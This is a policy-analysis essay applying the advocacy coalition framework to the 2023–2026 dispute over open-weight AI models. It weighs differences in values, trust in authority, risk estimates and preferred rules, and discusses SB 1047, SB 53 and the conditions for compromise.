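People who disagree over deep values should behave differently from people who disagree over the details of a bill. The table lists the behavior expected at each level of disagreement and compares it with what people did.

| Level of the split | What one would expect | What happened between 2023 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | The sides divide along general political lines, and neither minds the outcome the other fears | The free-market R Street Institute and the AI Now Institute both defended openness; a Democrat and a Republican jointly rebuked Meta; many people feared both monopoly and catastrophe |
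| Policy core | People with the same goals draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and changes of detail do not end their opposition | The groups around Elizabeth Seger and Sayash Kapoor studied much the same risks and recommended different defaults; the AI Alliance still opposed SB 1047 after the amendments |
| Secondary | Better drafting wins over most opponents | The EU gave most open developers lighter duties; California passed SB 53 without the clauses that had troubled them most |

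Most of this evidence points to the policy core. But the reasoning becomes circular if an observer assigns beliefs to the policy core because people refuse to give them up, since no evidence could then count against the framework. The observer has to classify each belief by how much of the subject it covers, and only then check how firmly people held it. "Powerful models will be too dangerous to publish" covers the whole subject, whereas "the shutdown rule should apply only to copies the developer controls" covers one clause. Wiener gave way on the shutdown rule within months, but few prominent people changed their minds about the danger of powerful models.

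However, the levels do not show why the two sides split. Differences in their ultimate values, their trust in central authority, their estimates of the danger, or the rules they preferred could have divided them.

### Ultimate values

Several people signed both the extinction statement and Mozilla's, which they could not easily have done if the two sides had wanted different kinds of world. LeCun also told Tegmark that they would both regard control by a few companies as a catastrophe. The two sides do not divide along general political lines either.

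One real difference in values is how much weight to give future generations. Nick Bostrom showed in 2016 that this could decide whether a person favoured openness, since extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Giving them more weight raises the stakes but does not determine which danger is greater, because a lasting dictatorship would also harm people for centuries. Someone who cares greatly about the distant future could accept Jeremy Howard's warning about monopoly and support open weights for that reason.

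People can also differ in how they decide what is right. Sabatier and Weible distinguish following rules from maximising good consequences, and expect compromise to be harder when the two sides reason differently. Someone who thought that everyone had a right to publish software would defend that right whatever the marginal risk. Some openness advocates argued this way, for instance when they told the Commerce Department that controls on weights might violate free speech. But they also accepted that clear evidence of added risk could justify restrictions, which an absolute right would rule out. Howard also argued mainly from consequences, comparing what would happen under licensing and under openness.

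The importance people attach to each outcome could still affect their position, as the invented case of Cleo shows. Alexander, for one, took monopoly much more seriously in 2026 than in 2015. Few other participants said how bad they thought one outcome was compared with the other, so it is hard to know how often these judgments changed a person's position.

### Trust in central authority

People who agree about how dangerous a model is may still disagree about whom to trust with it. The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, makes the fullest case against relying on a few trusted parties. It contrasts two ways of dealing with dangerous uses of AI.

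One approach is nonproliferation, in which governments or companies use licences, export controls or a ban on open weights to try to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. The alternative is resilience, which means preparing society so that misuse does less damage. Governments can improve incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, control dangerous laboratory materials and help people who defend computer networks use AI themselves.

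Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because they think restriction will stop working. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep the technology scarce. They also think restriction makes society fragile. If everyone depends on a few models, one flaw affects everyone at once, and if the weights leak, society will have neglected its other defences. Restriction would also limit the deep access needed for some safety research to the staff of a few companies. A person can accept this argument without thinking regulators are corrupt, as long as they think regulators will sometimes fail.

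The best reply is that resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it. People can download a model in hours but may need years to build defences against it. Dario Amodei made this point about vaccines. On this view, restriction gives people time to put in place the measures Narayanan and Kapoor want, and developers can publish a model once defences are ready, as Seger and her colleagues proposed.

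Open models have followed closed ones by about a year or less, so restricting them may give governments little extra time, and governments may waste it. Howard's supporters could add that a monopoly might be just as permanent as a leak. But a company becomes entrenched through many decisions over several years, some of which voters, courts or competitors can reverse, while a single release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be enough for a catastrophe. That is a good reason to treat a few exceptional models differently, but a weak one for a broad licensing system, which officials might extend to ordinary models and would find hard to dismantle.

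The dispute over SB 1047 shows why trust matters even when nobody proposes a licence. Anyone sure that open models added little danger should have expected them to pass the bill's safety test. Such a person might still have opposed the bill because of its cost, or because they feared that the attorney general, a judge or a nervous company would misjudge a safe model. Much of the opposition makes sense only if opponents feared such misjudgments.

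The risk side's trust in authority had limits, however. Bengio wanted outside auditors, secure public laboratories and limits on profit-driven companies because he distrusted the firms building AI. He seems to have thought that the public could supervise a few known organisations more easily than an unlimited number of anonymous users. Howard thought those organisations would become too powerful for anyone to supervise. Both men feared abuse of power but disagreed about where it would be easier to prevent.

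### Estimates of danger

Different estimates of danger explain some of the sharpest disagreements. LeCun called fears of extreme risk preposterous, while Bengio wanted governments to prepare for systems that could escape human control. Someone who accepts LeCun's estimate has little reason to give up any openness, even if they share all of Bengio's values.

When people's estimates changed, their policies often changed too. Connor Leahy went from defending the release of GPT-J to campaigning for limits on training, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 after finding how good it was at hacking. Neither needed new values to change course, although commercial or political considerations may also have influenced Z.ai.

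Estimates also help explain why the two sides could agree about existing models but not about future ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute said in 2024 that existing models probably posed no catastrophic risk. Openness advocates could accept that, but they were less willing to accept rules for models that did not yet exist. Nobody can test a future model, so both sides had to extrapolate, and neither side's forecasts have proved especially reliable. The specialists who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help novices, while people who expected dangerous hacking abilities to remain a distant concern had to revise that view by 2026.

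Howard is the main exception. Persuading him that AI would be extremely powerful might even have strengthened his opposition to licensing, because it would then matter more who controlled it. As the example of Ana and Ben showed, evidence about misuse does not settle a disagreement about concentration of power.

### Preferred rules

If the two sides had differed mainly over rules, they should have been able to compromise, and on many points they did. Bengio, for example, supported a bill that did not require licences. Openness advocates accepted that safety must be a core consideration, and risk groups accepted that officials should compare a model with existing tools. Legislators dropped the requirement that developers shut down copies of their models held by other people.

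Bletchley's participants, the Commerce Department's officials and Amodei all left open the difficult question of what to do with a model that fails its safety tests. Any answer decides whether the law can ever override a developer's choice to publish. Sabatier and Weible call positions of this type "policy core policy preferences", meaning preferences that concern the whole subject, attract a lot of attention and have divided people for some time. They suspected that such preferences hold coalitions together more firmly than anything else.

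The AI Alliance could therefore compromise on some rules, such as by accepting a narrower shutdown duty, without changing its beliefs. The one thing it could not accept without changing them was responsibility for cheap modifications made by strangers.

### Ranking the four causes

One way to rank the causes is to imagine that everyone came to agree about one of them while everything else stayed the same.

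Different estimates of danger matter most because agreement about danger would settle the most cases. If good evidence showed that a particular model would let novices start a pandemic, most openness advocates would have to support withholding it by their own test. Most risk groups would have little reason to object to the release of a model shown to be harmless. Howard and a few activists might still disagree, but they would have far fewer allies.

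Trust in central authority comes second. If everybody trusted some public body to test models fairly, Howard would lose his main objection to licensing, and the burden of proof would matter less. LeCun would still think the body was guarding against an imaginary danger. When evidence was poor, trust had more influence than this ranking suggests, because people had to decide who got the benefit of the doubt. Evidence has been poor for most of the dispute, so the order of these two causes is less certain than the rest of the ranking.

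Preferred rules rank third because, although people fought over them constantly, they mostly chose them based on what they already believed about danger and trust. Ultimate values rank last because the two sides shared so many of them. A difference in how people weigh catastrophe against monopoly may be hidden behind some of their factual claims, and it would rank higher if someone measured it and found it large.

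The order of the four also varies between people. Danger best explains LeCun's position, and trust best explains Howard's. For Meta, which closed its flagship model and then promised to reopen the line within four months, commercial interest explains more than any of the four.

### Could better manners have prevented the quarrel?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed the split in a talk to effective altruists in Boston before the 2024 US presidential election. He said that some people see the risk from AI as anarchy, in which small groups gain the power to do enormous harm, and want central control to prevent it. Others see the risk as concentration of power and want to spread the technology. He thought both had reasonable concerns, and warned that the safety movement could do damage if it blocked open models that researchers needed or centralised control of AI. He suggested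 designing institutions with strong checks and balances, as the framers of the US Constitution had done.

When Ngo posted the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum the following year, a reader commented that safety advocates had failed to appreciate open-source supporters' concerns about power, and that this had polarised the two groups unnecessarily. Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, disagreed, pointing out that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main objections and that several of its authors had written about concentrated power before. In his view, Howard was angry because he found licensing itself morally outrageous, so anyone who believed that some licensing was justified would anger open-source supporters, however politely they wrote.

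O'Keefe also recalled a seminar at which he and his colleagues asked Howard whether he would still release an AI system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like voting. Howard answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. O'Keefe thought this avoided the question of what to do if Howard was wrong. Howard may also have considered the comparison too unrealistic to be useful. He did not take part in the forum discussion, and O'Keefe was defending his own paper.

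The critic conceded that some anger was inevitable but thought it need not have been so strong. Howard considered concentrated power the central issue, so a brief acknowledgement of it late in a long paper was unlikely to satisfy him. Safety advocates might have gained other allies by taking the subject more seriously. The critic added that safety advocates could not blame the bitterness over SB 1047 entirely on investors and enthusiasts for fast progress. O'Keefe agreed that the paper should have discussed centralisation more, but he rejected starting from a compromise because researchers would then have to hide what they thought was the best policy.

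O'Keefe was right about the disagreement itself. Howard had reviewed a draft at two of the authors' invitation, so rudeness can hardly explain his reply. But the critic was right about how many people joined the opposition, because the shutdown rule in the early version of SB 1047 gave every publisher of open weights a good reason to fight the bill. In Europe, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI asked for proportionate duties rather than none. A careful proposal would not have won over Howard, but it might have kept some of these organisations neutral.

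### Young coalitions with mixed motives

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed the framework for conflicts that last a decade or more, but the public fight over open weights began only in 2023. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave as the framework predicts when a subject is new. They count a subject as new when the issue has just reached the political agenda, governments have made little or no policy on it, and it is unclear which authority is responsible. All three conditions applied to open weights in 2023.

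The researchers surveyed organisations involved in three Swiss debates and received answers from 22 on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on resistance to antibiotics. Each organisation ranked its general priorities, gave its opinion of particular rules and named the others it worked with. A computer then sorted the organisations into two groups by their general priorities and, separately, into two groups by the rules they preferred.

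Sorting organisations by their general priorities produced different groups from sorting them by their positions on particular rules. In the fracking debate, six green and left-wing organisations stood apart in their general priorities, while four entirely different organisations stood apart on particular rules because they opposed a ban. Organisations also often worked with people outside their own group. In the food-waste debate, members of the smaller group by general priorities reported 25 per cent of the possible links with the other group but only 17 per cent of the possible links with each other.

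The samples were small, and Ingold and colleagues did not survey any established debates for comparison. They noted that shared beliefs do not always predict cooperation in older conflicts. But their results are a good reason not to treat the two sides of the open-weights dispute as settled coalitions. AI Now and Meta signed the same statement while disagreeing about corporate power. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation's political arm sponsored SB 1047, wrote papers with staff of Hugging Face, which had criticised the bill.

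Motives were mixed as well. Sabatier and Weible cite research on offshore oil leasing which found that self-interest mattered more to commercial organisations than to ideological ones. Similarly, Meta's behaviour changed with its market position, whereas the Future of Life Institute was calling for a pause in both 2023 and 2026. Meta's statements changed within four months, which is too fast for all of them to have expressed core beliefs.

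### What studies of AI policy have found

A few researchers have applied the framework to AI, though none made open weights their main subject. The closest in time, *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* (2025), divides participants in AI policymaking during Joe Biden's presidency into "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. It concludes that the first group succeeded in keeping regulation limited.

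That division does not fit the dispute over weights very well. Mozilla wanted both binding rules for developers and protection for open models, while Andreessen Horowitz defended open models and opposed much regulation. A study of regulation would put them in different coalitions, but a study of openness would put them in the same one. OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed but opposed SB 1047, so they would also be on the opposite side from the bill's sponsors.

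In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined how American state legislatures dealt with AI between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 legislators or their offices in 44 states and studied four debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Republicans and Democrats often cooperated at first because neither party had an established position. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised, AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

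The dispute over weights followed a similar course. In 2023, people with very different views could sign Mozilla's statement because it proposed no law. Once Wiener wrote a bill, they had to decide whether to support imposing a particular duty on particular companies.

Jacobson and colleagues also describe "subsystem shopping", in which people try to move a new issue into whichever established policy field suits them. The March 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary is a likely example. Its signatories feared that officials would treat weights as a matter of export control, where security agencies have the most influence, so they asked the department to also consult the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science. Whether officials treat weights as a security or a competition problem affects whether they start by asking who might misuse them or who is shut out of the market.

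*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares what organisations told the European Commission in a 2020 consultation with the resulting AI Act. The consultation came before the argument about open language models became prominent, so it can show what respondents believed about AI regulation in general but little about this dispute.

### One phrase for several fears

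Both sides warned of "concentrated power", which is the strongest evidence that they shared a value. But they often meant different things by the phrase, and open weights would help with some of these fears more than others.

| Who used the idea | Whose power they feared | What they wanted done about it |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Dominant companies that keep out competitors | Competition law, open markets and open source |
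| LeCun | Companies that control what people read and know | Open models to which people everywhere contribute |
| Howard | A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI | No licensing of development, and wide access to full models |
| Bengio | Unelected individuals and profit-driven companies | Public laboratories and a duty to share the benefits |
| Amodei | An authoritarian state with stronger AI than its rivals | Limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment |

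Open weights help directly with high prices and dependence on one supplier. They do less to counter a government that trains a secret model for its army, and may even help that government if it can copy the best published work. They also do little to change who owns the chips, as critics of Meta pointed out in 2023. So even if LeCun was right that he and Tegmark both feared control by a few companies, he could still be wrong to expect them to want the same remedy.

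Howard, Bengio and LeCun would all object to a world in which two or three companies controlled the best AI and answered to nobody. Their agreement makes it less likely that their ultimate values differed, but it is too vague to show that they agreed on whether monopoly or catastrophe was worse.

### What a bargain would have needed

People with different policy core beliefs can sometimes negotiate, and Sabatier and Weible list nine conditions that help. The basic one is that every side finds the existing situation unacceptable. In the United States, developers could generally publish their own models' weights without permission. If talks failed, openness advocates kept most of what they wanted, so they had little reason to concede anything. They bargained more seriously in Brussels and Sacramento, where lawmakers looked likely to act anyway.

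Agreements are also more likely when the losers have nowhere else to appeal. In California, opponents of the amended SB 1047 could still ask Governor Newsom to veto it, and he did.

Other conditions concern the talks themselves. All the important groups should be present, a neutral person should lead, and funding should come from more than one side. The same people should meet at least six times over about a year, because trust takes time. The Bletchley summit lasted two days. Mozilla's meetings at Columbia and in San Francisco went into more depth, but no one who wrote up the results listed an affiliation with a catastrophic-risk group. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* was written by researchers from both sides, who agreed on a list of technical questions. This fits Sabatier and Weible's view that people can negotiate over a conflict only if a substantial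 part of it concerns facts.

Negotiators can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends such "incompletely theorized agreements" between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. Both groups could, for instance, support measures to protect public debate from manipulation by AI.

Both sides could support testing models before release, but for different reasons. Risk groups could support it because tests might reveal a dangerous ability, while openness advocates could support it because tests might show that a model was safe to publish. Such an agreement lasts until a model fails a test, when the two reasons lead to opposite demands.

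Public computing power avoids that problem, since neither side's reasons for supporting it later become reasons to oppose it. LAION and Bengio both asked for public laboratories in 2023, and even critics of SB 1047 such as Mozilla praised its plan for CalCompute. The 2024 veto blocked the plan because it was in the same bill as the disputed safety duties, and California revived it a year later in SB 53.
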